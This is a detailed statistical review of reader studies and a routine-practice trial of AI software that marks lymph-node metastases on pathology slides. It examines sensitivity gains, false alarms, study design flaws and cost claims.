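| Largest deposit | Slides | Correct without AI | Correct with AI | Median time without AI | Median time with AI |
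|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macrometastasis | 24 | 143 of 144 (99.3%) | 144 of 144 (100%) | 166.7 s | 112.2 s |
| Micrometastasis | 24 | 118 of 144 (81.9%) | 138 of 144 (95.8%) | 142.2 s | 99.4 s |
| Isolated tumour cells | 13 | 53 of 78 (67.9%) | 75 of 78 (96.2%) | 139.7 s | 103.4 s |
| None (negative slide) | 19 | 107 of 114 (93.9%) | 96 of 114 (84.2%) | 178.9 s | 127.7 s |

Across the positive slides, sensitivity rose from 85.8% to 97.5%. Almost none of the gain came from macrometastases, which the readers already found without AI. The gain on small deposits may matter more in stomach cancer than in breast cancer. Huang and colleagues cite a 2021 update to American guidelines that recommended chemotherapy after surgery for some early stomach cancers with micrometastases or isolated tumour cells, but describe the evidence on prognosis as conflicting.

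The readers also agreed more closely on how many nodes were positive. Huang and colleagues measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the six counts divided by their average. Its median fell from 0.35 to 0, so with AI all six pathologists gave the same count on at least half of the slides. Closer agreement doesn't prove that the counts were accurate, since an incorrect highlight could lead all six to the same wrong count.

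The median time per slide fell from 161.2 to 110.5 seconds, or 31.5%. The saving was similar for every kind of slide, whereas LYNA saved a lot of time on micrometastases and hardly any on macrometastases. This is probably because the program does much of the counting. A pathologist sees a large stomach-cancer metastasis within seconds but still has to go through all the other nodes and count them. Huang and colleagues estimate that the program would save the whole department roughly 1,000 minutes a year, or about 17 hours, based on the 1,294 slides the hospital collected in 2019.

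### What false alarms cost in time

The program gives each node a score. A cut-off of 0.4 gave a reasonable balance between misses and false alarms, with a specificity of 98.6% per node. For use with pathologists, Huang and colleagues lowered the cut-off to 0.15 so that the program would catch more metastases and the pathologists would dismiss the extra false alarms. Specificity per slide would be lower than 98.6%, because a slide in the hospital's test set held nearly six nodes on average. If errors on different nodes are independent, about 8% of negative slides with six nodes would have at least one false alarm at a cut-off of 0.4, and more would at 0.15.

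A false alarm makes the pathologist examine an area that would otherwise have needed only a glance. With the software, negative slides with a false alarm took a median of 146.3 seconds to read, compared with 119.1 seconds for those without one (P = 0.047). Negative slides had taken 178.9 seconds unassisted, so a false alarm used up nearly half of the time saved. On a few slides, the false alarm made the assisted reading slower than the unassisted one.

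But slides that confuse the software may also be slower for people, whether or not anything marks them. A small study of bladder-cancer nodes allows a rough check. Gorczynski, Tarján and Neittaanmäki (2026), in *Deep learning-assisted detection of lymph node metastases in bladder cancer*, timed two pathologists on ten negative slides, four of which had false marks. Their averages imply the following times:

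| | Four slides with false marks | Six slides without |
|---|---|---|
| Pathologist 1, unassisted | 51 s | 48 s |
| Pathologist 1, with AI | 20 s | 8 s |
| Pathologist 2, unassisted | 139 s | 87 s |
| Pathologist 2, with AI | 15 s | 5 s |

Without the software, the first pathologist was about equally slow on both groups of slides, so the extra 11 seconds or so seem to have come from checking the false marks. For the second, the four slides were harder even without the software. Both still read these slides much faster with it. The false marks were tiny, and each slide had only one to seven of them, so they don't take long to check.

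### How a slide set rich in small deposits enlarges the gain

The overall gain in sensitivity is a weighted average of the gains for each size of deposit. If $w_k$ is the share of positive slides whose largest deposit is of size $k$, then

$$\text{gain} = \sum_k w_k\,\left(Se_k^{\text{with AI}} - Se_k^{\text{without}}\right)$$

The weights depend on the choice of slides, not on the software. Huang and colleagues chose a set rich in small deposits, but their earlier test on 1,156 nodes had a more ordinary mix because it used every slide from 30 cases. Of its 295 positive nodes, 58 had only micrometastases, 28 had only isolated tumour cells, and the other 209 presumably had macrometastases.

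| Largest deposit | Gain with AI (points) | Share in the reader study | Share in the ordinary sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macrometastasis | 0.7 | 39.3% | 70.8% |
| Micrometastasis | 13.9 | 39.3% | 19.7% |
| Isolated tumour cells | 28.2 | 21.3% | 9.5% |
| **Average gain** | | **11.7 points** | **5.9 points** |

The same pathologists with the same software would thus gain 5.9 points instead of 11.7. In the ordinary mix, their sensitivity would rise from 92.9% without the software to 98.8% with it.

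This is only approximate, because the ordinary sample counts nodes and the reader study counts slides. A slide with large metastases in six nodes adds six to the node count but only one to the slide count, so small deposits could make up a larger share of slides than of nodes. But the slide count also leaves out a small deposit when another node on the same slide has a bigger one, and it is hard to say which effect is stronger. The pathologists also did not mark every small deposit in the ordinary sample, so the true share of small deposits there may be somewhat higher.

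The proportion of negative slides matters even more. In the reader study, 61 of the 80 slides were positive. With the software, pathologists made 43 more correct readings of positive slides and 11 more false positives, which seems a good exchange. In real work the proportions are roughly reversed. Fayzullin, Savelov and colleagues (2026), in *Region‐Based Segmentation of Lymph Node Metastases in Whole‐Slide Images of Colorectal Cancer*, describe a week's workload of colorectal-cancer slides at a Moscow hospital, with 102 positive slides and 412 negative ones. If a pathologist read that many slides with the gains and losses seen at Chang Gung, the 5.9-point gain in sensitivity would mean six more metastases found, and the 9.6-point loss in specificity would mean about 40 more false positives.

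Few of those 40 false positives would end up as wrong diagnoses in practice, where a pathologist can order IHC or compare the suspicious area with the patient's original tumour. The readers in the study had only the HE slide. Huang and colleagues recommend IHC whenever a finding would change a patient from node-negative to node-positive. Most of the false positives would then lead to extra stains, which cost money and use up some of the time saved.

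### Why 19 negative slides are not enough

The estimate of 40 false positives rests on very little evidence. Of the 18 false-positive calls that readers made with the software, Huang and colleagues attribute 17 to its false alarms, and 16 of those were on three slides. One slide contained tightly packed histiocytes with an unusual blue fluid around them. Another had more than the usual number of small, thick-walled veins. The third had a floater, a stray scrap of tissue that had landed on the slide during preparation. At least five of the six pathologists accepted each of these false alarms as metastasis. On the other 16 negative slides, they made two errors in 96 readings.

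As with LYNA's micrometastasis slides, the readings are far from independent. Huang and colleagues report a specificity of 84.2% with the software and a 95% confidence interval of 76.2% to 90.4%, the interval that results from treating all 114 readings as independent. Counting slides instead, with 16 of 19 read correctly, gives the same specificity but an interval of 60.4% to 96.6%. Gorczynski and colleagues had the same problem with ten negative slides, on which their software alone had a specificity of 60%, with an interval of 26.2% to 87.8%.

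Luck in choosing the slides could easily have changed the conclusion. Suppose that one negative slide in ten has some feature that leads both the software and the people using it to call the slide positive. A random set of 19 would contain no such slide about one time in seven, and the researchers would then have reported no loss of specificity. It would contain three or more about three times in ten. If the true specificity is 90%, the margin of error from the choice of slides is about 13 percentage points with 19 slides and 6 with the 98 benign slides that Paige used.

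Huang and colleagues suspect that their slide set also changed how the pathologists behaved. Nearly half of the slides had small deposits, so readers had good reason to believe a highlight even when they couldn't see much there. The researchers expect false alarms to do less harm in an ordinary caseload, which is plausible, but they had not tested it. A high proportion of positives can't be the whole explanation, because LYNA's readers dismissed every false outline although two thirds of their slides were positive. The similarity between diffuse stomach cancer and ordinary histiocytes probably matters too, since it makes a false highlight in a stomach-cancer node harder to rule out by eye.

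### The same pattern in 2026

The reader study of LYDIA, which Kalykakis and colleagues published in September 2026, supports the finding on sensitivity. As at Chang Gung, sensitivity rose most for the smallest deposits. On slides from breast, colon, lung and skin cancers, it rose from 95.0% to 98.3% for macrometastases, from 78.3% to 85.0% for micrometastases and from 40.0% to 70.0% for isolated tumour cells. If the deposit sizes were weighted as in Chang Gung's ordinary sample, the overall gain would shrink from 10.0 points to about 6.5. Average reading time fell from 90 to 61 seconds, though practice may explain some of the drop, since the readers began unaided.

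The gain in sensitivity for isolated tumour cells is the least likely to carry over to other products. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues report that in the CONFIDENT-B trial, the Visiopharm app outlined 95.8% of micrometastases but only 44.4% of isolated tumour cells, and readers can't get much help with deposits that the software leaves unmarked. AI also doesn't always raise sensitivity. In the study by Vazzano and colleagues, the six Ohio State pathologists read faster with the same company's app but no more accurately.

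Specificity rose from 89.2% to 92.5% among LYDIA's readers, whereas it fell among Chang Gung's. With four readers and 30 negative slides, this was nine false-positive calls instead of 13. That difference of four calls on 30 slides is no more reliable than Chang Gung's difference of 11 calls on 19 slides. The evidence that marking helps pathologists find small deposits is fairly good, since it comes from several programs and several cancers. It is still unclear whether marking makes them more or less likely to call a clean node positive, and finding out would take a study with hundreds of negative slides.

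## Reader studies in which AI saved time but left accuracy unchanged

At Ohio State University, six pathologists read lymph-node slides in 23% less time with AI than without it and made exactly as many mistakes. Vazzano and colleagues, who published the study in January 2026, conclude that the software saves time without reducing accuracy. However, practice may explain some of the time saved, and the study was too small to rule out a moderate loss of accuracy. A bladder-cancer study from August 2026 reports faster reading and perfect accuracy, but its slides were probably too easy to reveal a difference in accuracy.

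### The Ohio State result

Visiopharm had trained its app on nodes from breast and colon cancer, with 300 cases of each. The Ohio State team tested whether it would also help with other cancers, using 172 slides from 78 cases that covered 12 types of tumour from 15 organ systems. Metastasis was present in 69 slides and absent in 103. Five of the six readers were qualified pathologists and one was in training. The error counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

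| | HE alone | HE with AI | HE with IHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean sensitivity | 88.65% | 89.13% | 95.41% |
| Positive slides missed (414 readings) | 47 | 45 | 19 |
| Mean specificity | 96.44% | 96.12% | 98.55% |
| False positives (618 readings) | 22 | 24 | 9 |
| All errors (1,032 readings) | 69 | 69 | 28 |
| Mean time per slide | 54.7 s | 42.1 s | 26.2 s |
| Median time per slide | 30 s | 19 s | 10 s |

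With AI, the six readers together caught two more positive slides and had two more false positives. Each increase averages a third of a slide per reader.

IHC removed 28 of the readers' 47 misses (60%), so they had room to improve, but AI removed two (4%). LYNA removed about half of its readers' misses on micrometastases, and the Chang Gung program removed more than 80% of its readers' misses on positive slides.

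One possible reason is that the Ohio State readers had mostly seen the tumour cells and judged them harmless. An outline shows a pathologist where to look, but a stain is needed to show that the cells are carcinoma. This explanation is fairly plausible because the researchers used only slides that already had IHC, which American pathologists often order when the HE slide leaves them in doubt. It is hard to check, since Vazzano and colleagues don't break the results down by size of deposit.

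The totals could also hide changes that cancel out. A net gain of two detections could mean that AI led to two extra detections and changed nothing else, or that readers found 20 metastases they had missed before and missed 18 they had found before. A laboratory would want to know which, because in the second case the software would be causing errors as well as preventing them.

### Why the accuracy test could not have found a difference

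Vazzano and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between any two of the three runs, even though IHC cut errors by more than half. They describe accuracy, sensitivity and specificity as comparable across the runs.

The researchers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares each reader's score in one run with the same reader's score in another. If AI made no difference, each reader would be as likely to improve as to get worse, and all six would change in the same direction 2 times in 64. That gives a P value of 0.031, the lowest possible with six readers. Because the researchers made three comparisons, they multiplied each P value by three to guard against chance findings. This raised the lowest possible value to 0.094, above the usual threshold of 0.05, so no difference in accuracy could have been significant, however large.

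The P value for the difference in sensitivity between IHC and AI equals this minimum, 0.09375. So all six readers had higher sensitivity with IHC than with AI, but the difference was still not statistically significant.

A difference in reading time could reach significance much more easily. The P value for reading time with AI versus HE alone is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Six readers could never produce a value that small, so the researchers must have compared individual readings, of which there were 1,032 in each run. Because the study was very sensitive to differences in time but could not detect differences in accuracy, it was almost certain to find "faster, with no significant loss of accuracy" if the readers sped up at all.

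### What a non-inferiority test would require

*Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) calls treating "not significant" as "no difference" one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science. A non-significant result may mean that any difference is tiny, or that the study was too small to detect a large one. To tell these apart, researchers have to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then test whether the data exclude a difference that large.

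For AI prescreening, the concern is mainly that accuracy might fall, so the appropriate version is a non-inferiority test. Let $\delta$ be sensitivity with AI minus sensitivity without it, and let $M$ be the margin, the largest loss that the researchers are willing to accept. The test starts by assuming that AI is unacceptably worse and asks whether the data contradict that:

$$H_0: \delta \le -M \qquad\qquad H_1: \delta > -M$$

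AI passes the non-inferiority test if the whole 95% confidence interval for $\delta$ lies above $-M$. A small or noisy study has a wide interval, so it tends to fail this test, whereas the same noise makes a finding of "no difference" more likely in an ordinary significance test.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, used mammograms from 115,973 women to test whether software reading alone was no more than five percentage points worse than the first human reader. The software's specificity was 94.3%, against 95.2% for the reader, and the confidence interval for the difference was so narrow that the software passed easily. In one subgroup of 2,192 women, the software's sensitivity was seven points higher than the reader's, but it failed the test because the subgroup contained few cancers and the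 interval ran from 10.3 points worse to 24.4 points better.

The Ohio State study had no margin, and the published totals aren't enough to calculate an interval. As a rough illustration, suppose readers changed their call on a tenth of the positive slides between the first two runs, about equally often in each direction. If all 414 readings were independent, the interval for the change in sensitivity would run from −2.6 to +3.5 points, and AI would pass with a five-point margin. If the six readers always changed their minds about the same slides, there would in effect be only 69 observations, the interval would run from −7.0 to +7.9 points, and AI would fail. The real interval probably lies between these two, but it could be wider than both because many of the slides came from the same patients.

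*Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* gives a worked example based on MRI scans of the aorta. With six readers and a margin of 0.03 in the area under the curve, a study needs 170 cases for an 80% chance of success, which is almost exactly the size of the Ohio State study. This calculation assumes that the new method is truly better by 0.02. If the two methods were equally good, the same six readers would need at least 470 cases.

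Choosing the margin is a medical decision. At the Moscow hospital with 102 positive slides a week, a five-point margin would permit about five extra missed slides a week. Most people would accept missed isolated tumour cells more readily than missed macrometastases, so a good study would set a separate margin for each and include enough slides of both.

### Three runs in the same order

All six readers completed the three runs in the same order, at least two weeks apart. Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, recommend alternating the order. But they found that 15 of 68 radiology experiments at risk of bias from readers' memories (22%) had at least one condition that every reader saw in the same position.

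Two weeks is a short gap between pathologists' readings of the same slides. In *Visual Memory Effects on Intraoperator Study Design* (2015), three pathologists correctly recognised 40% of slides they had seen two weeks earlier and 31% after four weeks, though some of those may have been lucky guesses. In *Do physicians remember cases?*, Brunyé, Konold and colleagues found no detectable effect of an earlier viewing on reading time, confidence or perceived difficulty after nine months or more. Few reader studies could wait that long, which is a good reason to balance the order of readings with and without AI instead.

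The fixed order probably exaggerates the Ohio State time saving, which was only 12.6 seconds per slide. Readers in the LYNA study saved more than that on negative slides through practice alone, though they may have had more to learn. LYNA still saved time when the order was balanced, so AI probably accounts for some of the Ohio State saving.

The effect on accuracy is harder to predict. If practice made the readers better, the AI run had an advantage, and equal scores would mean that the software had slightly lowered accuracy. But readers who remembered a slide may also have repeated their earlier answer, right or wrong. That would make the two runs look more alike than they would with fresh slides, and make it easier to conclude that accuracy had not changed.

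The readers did the IHC run last, after seeing each slide twice, which may partly explain why IHC was both the fastest and the most accurate method. In an earlier Ohio State study of the same app, *Artificial Intelligence-Aided Diagnosis of Breast Cancer Lymph Node Metastasis on Histologic Slides* (2023), AI was faster than IHC. Three pathologists averaged 0.6 minutes with AI-marked slides and 1.0 minutes with IHC slides, and the average concordance rate was about 99% for both. The published summary reports no reading from HE alone, so the study shows little about what the software added to an ordinary reading.

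That study also measured the app by itself on 234 sentinel nodes. The app marked all 46 nodes with metastases, but also 110 of the 188 without, a specificity of 41.5%. Histiocytes caused more than half of the false positives, and the pathologists recognised them readily. If the app was nearly as sensitive on the 2026 slides, most of the 45 misses with AI happened on slides where the app had outlined something.

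### The software's map in the reference standard

The Ohio State researchers consulted the AI map when they set the reference standard, so the AI influenced both the pathologists' assisted readings and the standard used to score them.

If the app outlines a cluster of harmless cells and the IHC is hard to interpret, the outline may persuade the researchers to call the slide positive. Readers who believe the same outline are then scored as correct, while readers working from HE alone, who rightly saw nothing wrong, are scored as missing a metastasis. The bias can also arise when the researchers look less carefully at a slide because it has no outline and overlook a real metastasis. A reader who finds it unaided is then given a false positive.

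A few mislabelled slides could change the result. If one harmless slide were labelled positive, and all six readers called it negative without AI but positive with AI, correcting the label would change the tie at 69 errors each to 63 errors without AI and 75 with it.

Probably few slides were mislabelled, because every slide had IHC and the researchers excluded equivocal cases. There is also a reasonable argument for consulting the map, since it can reveal tumour that everyone has overlooked. Vazzano and colleagues mention unpublished results from 60 later cases, in which the app detected two positive cases that pathologists would have missed even with IHC. But researchers can use the software's findings without changing the reference standard. In the CT study *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service for the Simultaneous Assessment*, experts reviewed the software's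 output after the main analysis to classify its detections, and they left the reference standard unchanged.

### Perfect scores in the bladder-cancer study

Gorczynski and colleagues trained a program on 66 slides from their own hospital in Gothenburg to test whether a small department could build its own useful tool. Two pathologists then read 29 other slides, 19 with metastases and 10 without, first unaided and two weeks later with AI. The median time fell from 9 to 4.2 seconds for one pathologist and from 12 to 4 seconds for the other. Gorczynski and colleagues report 100% sensitivity and specificity for both pathologists but don't give separate figures for the two rounds.

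Perfect scores leave no room for improvement, which statisticians call a ceiling effect. The effect was milder in the LYDIA study by Kalykakis and colleagues, where readers working without AI missed only 5% of slides with macrometastases. AI could therefore have raised sensitivity on those slides by at most five percentage points.

Easy slides can also make it harder to detect harm from the software. A pathologist who sees a large tumour within seconds will call it whether or not the software has marked it, so even bad software would do little damage. The Gothenburg slides seem to have been easy, since none had only micrometastases and the pathologists needed an average of about 10 seconds to call a positive slide without help. Software could pass a non-inferiority test on such slides without any evidence of how it affects detection of the small deposits that pathologists miss.

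Perfect scores on so few slides also do not prove near-perfect accuracy. The 95% confidence interval is 82.4% to 100% for 19 correct out of 19, and 69.2% to 100% for 10 out of 10. A pathologist whose true sensitivity was 95% would get all 19 right more than a third of the time.

The time saving was large, even allowing for some speed-up from practice in the second round. The medians may understate the saving in routine work, because two thirds of the test slides were positive and quick to read. On negative slides, the average reading time fell from 49 to 13 seconds for one pathologist and from 108 to 8.7 seconds for the other. Gorczynski and colleagues cite a larger study of bladder-cancer nodes that found a reduction of only about 23%.

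Nobody can search a whole slide of lymph nodes thoroughly in 8.7 seconds, so the second pathologist must have been checking the marked areas and trusting the software about the rest. This did no harm here because the software had marked all 19 positive slides. Gorczynski and colleagues argue that the software could probably find micrometastases too, since it marked patches of tumour smaller than 0.01 square millimetres. But those patches were on slides that also contained larger deposits, so missing one would not have changed any diagnosis in the test set.

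## CONFIDENT-B: a trial in routine practice

In CONFIDENT-B, pathologists at the University Medical Center Utrecht used the Visiopharm app for real diagnoses from September 2022 to May 2023, whereas no patient's treatment depended on the readers' decisions in the LYNA, Chang Gung or Ohio State studies. The pathologists recognised more small metastases on HE slides with AI than without it, but the trial included only 59 specimens with metastases, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The financial savings look smaller than the published figure.

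### How the trial worked

The pathologists examined 190 specimens from 182 patients with breast cancer or its early form, ductal carcinoma in situ. Each specimen included all the sentinel nodes from one side of the body, 1.65 on average. The laboratory alternated every two weeks between reading with the app and without it, which gave 100 specimens with AI and 90 without. Assigning each specimen at random would have been better, but the pathologists thought constant switching was impractical in a busy laboratory.

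Five breast pathologists took part, with between one and more than 30 years of experience. They worked to a rota, so the alternation spread them across both arms, although one read 52% of all specimens. Their laboratory had been fully digital since 2015, so they were already used to reading on a screen.

Both arms followed Utrecht's usual routine, which included IHC on spare sections from the same block whenever the pathologist saw no metastasis on the HE slides. Pathologists could therefore still find and report a metastasis they had missed on HE, which is one reason the hospital allowed the trial without each patient's consent.

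### What the primary endpoint measured

The trial's main outcome was "IHC use per detected metastasis". This sounds like a measure of laboratory spending, but it is really the pathologists' miss rate. Utrecht used IHC only after a negative HE reading, so the specimens that needed IHC to reveal a metastasis are exactly those in which the pathologist had missed it on HE:

$$\text{IHC use per detected metastasis} = \frac{\text{specimens with metastasis found only by IHC}}{\text{all specimens with metastasis}} = 1 - \text{sensitivity on HE}$$

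Unaided pathologists needed IHC in 15 of 34 specimens with metastasis (44.1%), and pathologists with AI needed it in 10 of 25 (40.0%). The relative risk was 0.907 (95% confidence interval 0.467 to 1.654), which is no evidence of a benefit. After adjusting for the size of the metastases, van Dooijeweert and colleagues obtained a relative risk of 0.680 (0.347 to 0.878). On that estimate, AI made pathologists about a third less likely to need IHC to find a metastasis of a given size.

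The endpoint leaves out the 131 specimens without metastasis, which account for most of the IHC. The researchers had based the trial's size on IHC use among all specimens, which they expected AI to reduce from 82% to 65%. But pathologists found no metastasis on HE in 85 of the 100 specimens with AI and 71 of the 90 (79%) without, so IHC use was probably higher with AI. This would be because fewer of the specimens in that arm contained metastases, not because of the software. Still, it contradicts the paper's statement that pathologists assessed IHC slides for a significantly lower proportion of nodes in the AI arm.

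### How the case mix hid the difference

The table shows how many specimens with metastasis the pathologists identified from the HE slides.

| Largest deposit | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated tumour cells | 0 of 7 (0%) | 3 of 11 (27.3%) |
| Micrometastasis | 7 of 14 (50.0%) | 8 of 10 (80.0%) |
| Macrometastasis | 12 of 13 (92.3%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| **All** | **19 of 34 (55.9%)** | **15 of 25 (60.0%)** |

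Sensitivity was higher with AI for every size of deposit, by 8 to 30 percentage points, but only 4 points higher overall. The pathologists with AI had a much harder set of metastases. Isolated tumour cells made up 44% of the metastases in the AI group and 21% in the unaided group, while macrometastases made up 16% and 38%, respectively.

A fair comparison applies each arm's detection rates to the same mix of deposits. Both arms together had 18 specimens with isolated tumour cells, 24 with micrometastases and 17 with macrometastases:

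$$Se_{\text{without AI}} = \frac{18 \times \frac{0}{7} + 24 \times \frac{7}{14} + 17 \times \frac{12}{13}}{59} = \frac{27.7}{59} \approx 47\%$$

$$Se_{\text{with AI}} = \frac{18 \times \frac{3}{11} + 24 \times \frac{8}{10} + 17 \times \frac{4}{4}}{59} = \frac{41.1}{59} \approx 70\%$$

The difference grows from 4 points to 23. The same calculation excluding isolated tumour cells still gives a difference of 20 points, from 68% without AI to 88% with it. In the LYDIA study, by contrast, excluding slides with isolated tumour cells halved the overall gain.

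Van Dooijeweert and colleagues made their adjustment with a log-binomial regression. In outline, the model is

$$\log P(\text{IHC needed}) = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{AI}} + \beta_{\text{size}}$$

where $\beta_{\text{AI}}$ is zero for unaided pathologists and $e^{\beta_{\text{AI}}}$ is the adjusted relative risk. A model of this form assumes that AI reduces the miss rate by the same proportion for every size of deposit. The actual ratios were 0.73 for isolated tumour cells, 0.40 for micrometastases and zero for macrometastases. Isolated tumour cells account for 15 of the 25 misses, which probably explains why the model's 0.680 is close to their ratio. The calculation above implies miss rates of 53% and 30%, a ratio of 0.57. By either method, AI prevented somewhere between a third and a half of the misses.

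Adjusting for size is reasonable because the deposits' sizes were fixed before anyone looked at the slides, and the researchers had named size in advance as a factor that could distort the comparison. They had also named tumour type, because lobular cancer is hard to see on HE. The AI arm had more specimens with wholly or partly lobular tumours (23 of 100, against 14 of 90), so this imbalance, if it mattered, would have made AI look worse.

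Chance is a more likely reason for the AI arm having fewer metastases than pathologists overlooking some. The laboratory used IHC to stain the specimens they called negative, which makes it unlikely that metastases were missed altogether.

### Why the counts are too small

The 23-point difference rests on very few specimens. For macrometastases, the difference is due to one missed case. For micrometastases, pathologists found 8 of 10 with AI and 7 of 14 without it (P = 0.21). If those with AI had missed two more micrometastases and those without it had found one more, the sensitivities would have been 60% and 57%.

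The uncertainty in the adjusted difference can be estimated roughly. If $w_k$ is the share of deposits of size $k$ in the combined mix, and each arm found a proportion $p$ of its $n$ specimens of that size, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var} = \sum_k w_k^2 \left[ \frac{p_{k,\text{AI}}\,(1-p_{k,\text{AI}})}{n_{k,\text{AI}}} + \frac{p_{k,0}\,(1-p_{k,0})}{n_{k,0}} \right]$$

where the subscript 0 marks the unaided arm. This gives a margin of 17 points, so the true gain could be anywhere from about 5 to 40 points. Even that range is too narrow. The formula treats 0 of 7 and 4 of 4 as exact, because $p(1-p)$ is zero for both, and it ignores the fact that one pathologist read half of the specimens.

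A trial with separate patients in each arm needs many more cases than a crossover study. If AI raised sensitivity for micrometastases from 50% to 80%, a trial would need close to 40 micrometastases per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That means about 300 specimens per arm at Utrecht's rate of one micrometastasis in eight specimens. If the true gain were the eight points measured with LYNA, each arm would need more than 2,000 specimens.

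The gain may also depend on Utrecht's routine. Pathologists there who worked without AI knew that IHC would follow, and they found only half of the micrometastases. In a laboratory that relies on HE alone, pathologists might start from a higher sensitivity, as the LYNA readers did, and gain less.

### Positive calls that nobody checked

The pathologists diagnosed metastasis from HE in 34 specimens, 19 without AI and 15 with it. The laboratory did not check these specimens with IHC, so the trial has no figure for specificity. If a pathologist had mistaken a cluster of histiocytes for cancer, the error would have counted as a correctly detected metastasis.

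Any false positives would also have raised the measured sensitivity. If two of the 15 positive calls with AI were wrong, the true sensitivity was 13 of 23, or 57%, instead of 60%.

Van Dooijeweert and colleagues consider extra false positives with AI highly unlikely. They cite the 2023 Ohio State study of the same app, in which one of three pathologists made a single false-positive call in 102 cases with AI, and argue that specialists know the pitfalls and the consequences for patients. This is fairly persuasive for breast specialists reading breast nodes. But on other cancers, the six Ohio State readers in the later study called almost 4% of negative slides positive, with or without AI. At that rate, Utrecht's pathologists would have made about five false-positive calls in the whole trial, a substantial part of the 34. Staining one section next to the suspected tumour in each of the 34 specimens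 would have cost about €850 and largely settled the question.

### Yellow, orange and red outlines

For each region of the slide, the app's neural network produces raw outputs for the possible classes. A softmax function turns them into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. With two classes, tumour and normal, and raw outputs $z_t$ and $z_n$, the score for tumour is

$$s = \frac{e^{z_t}}{e^{z_t} + e^{z_n}}$$

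The app draws its outlines in yellow at 50%, orange at 80% and red at 95% on this scale. Visiopharm calls these three cut-offs operating points. The formula does not tie a score to how often it is right, which is why the company warns about the percentages.

On slides with false outlines, the researchers counted an average of 7.1 yellow, 1.7 orange and 1.7 red ones. If all nine or so slides in a specimen were like that, the pathologist would have almost a hundred outlines to check. Most false outlines were around blood vessels, histiocytes, germinal centres, nerves and clusters of mole cells, and the pathologists recognised them easily. They were about twice as common in patients who had received drugs before surgery, for whom finding even isolated tumour cells can change treatment.

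According to Visiopharm, the red setting gives the best balance between sensitivity and specificity. However, the researchers counted a metastasis as found if the app had outlined it in any colour. The app's sensitivity of 95.8% for micrometastases (23 of 24) therefore applies to a pathologist who examines every outline, down to the yellow ones. A pathologist who examined only the red outlines would presumably miss more micrometastases.

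This is probably how the pathologist missed the micrometastasis that the app had partly outlined in yellow and orange. The researchers assume that the pathologist never examined those outlines, since so few yellow ones contain cancer. Yet the participating pathologists said that they checked every outline unless they had already seen an obvious metastasis. The pathologist either overlooked this one or looked at it and dismissed it, and IHC then revealed the tumour.

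The same thing happened with isolated tumour cells, which are smaller deposits. The app outlined them in five of the 11 specimens in the AI arm, but the pathologists called only three positive. Moving from one outline to the next is slow when there are many yellow ones. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues want the program to collect the outlines into three galleries, one per colour, so that pathologists can review them quickly. They call this a mandatory next step before routine use.

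### Costs and reading times

The trial used 1,335 IHC stains, which cost about €33,000 at an estimated €25 each. For specimens in which IHC revealed a metastasis, the laboratory used 85 stains in the AI arm and 150 in the arm without AI. Averaged over all specimens with metastasis, these stains cost €85 per specimen with AI and €110 without. The laboratory used the remaining 1,100 stains, 82% of the total, on specimens in which IHC revealed no metastasis. AI cannot avoid those stains as long as the laboratory stains every specimen that looks negative.

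Van Dooijeweert and colleagues estimate that AI saved about €3,000 during the trial, comparing the actual bill of €33,275 with an estimated €36,450 without AI. The estimated bill corresponds to 162 specimens at nine stains each, but the laboratory stained 154 specimens and used an average of 8.7 stains on each. If both bills are calculated at nine stains per specimen, the saving falls to the cost of staining eight specimens, or €1,800.

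Neither figure includes the price of the software. The researchers say that companies informally suggested €1–3 per image, and they consider this easily outweighed by the €25 saved on each stain avoided. However, a laboratory pays for every slide the software analyses and avoids stains on only a few. The AI arm had about 945 HE slides, so at those prices the software would have cost about €945 to €2,835, which could easily cancel the saving.

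Other laboratories might save more. Of the 16 Dutch laboratories surveyed, 12 apply IHC to every specimen before anyone looks at the HE slides. They could skip IHC for any specimen in which a pathologist with AI sees metastasis on HE. But they would have to wait for that reading before starting IHC, which takes from a few hours to a day.

Pathologists took an average of 3 minutes 41 seconds to read the HE slides of a specimen with AI, compared with 6 minutes 4 seconds without it. The specimens timed with AI also had more slides, so the averages were roughly 19 seconds per slide with AI, compared with 49 without it. But these times come from only 27 specimens, and one pathologist provided 23 of the measurements. A researcher with a stopwatch sat beside the pathologist during the readings. The researchers advise caution, partly because pathologists might read more slowly if they could not count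 on IHC afterwards.

Even if the difference is real, saving 2 minutes 23 seconds on each of 190 specimens would total about seven and a half hours over the eight-month trial. The four pathologists who used the app gave it average scores of 4.5 out of 5 for wanting to continue using it and 4.25 for making the work more enjoyable.

### Should AI replace some of the IHC?

The large savings would come from no longer staining most negative specimens. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues propose that pathologists use AI on every specimen and order IHC for an HE-negative specimen only if the patient had drug treatment before surgery. They reason that IHC mostly reveals isolated tumour cells, which rarely affect the treatment of other patients. Of the 18 patients in the trial whose largest deposits were isolated tumour cells, only five had received drug treatment before surgery. The researchers estimate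 that the policy would save €7,500–12,500 per 100 specimens, again without counting the cost of the software.

The risk is that pathologists would also miss micrometastases. The researchers argue that the app effectively missed none of the 24, because the one it failed to mark lay in tissue burnt during surgery and was visible only on the IHC slide. They acknowledge that the app could still miss some in later cases. Zero misses in 24 is statistically compatible with a miss rate above one in ten.

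That case should still count when judging the new policy. The software cannot mark tumour that isn't visible on the HE slide, but IHC revealed the micrometastasis, and a laboratory that had stopped using IHC would have missed it. The decision should rest on how often a pathologist using the app misses a micrometastasis on HE, which happened in two of ten cases, rather than on the app's own sensitivity.

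At that rate, and with Utrecht's mix of patients, the policy would miss about 1.5 micrometastases per 100 specimens in patients who had not had drug treatment before surgery. The confidence interval for the pathologists' sensitivity (44.4% to 97.5%) gives a range of 0.2 to 4. The laboratory would save roughly €5,000–8,500 for each micrometastasis missed. These estimates are rough, and pathologists might search the HE slides more carefully if they knew that no stain would follow.

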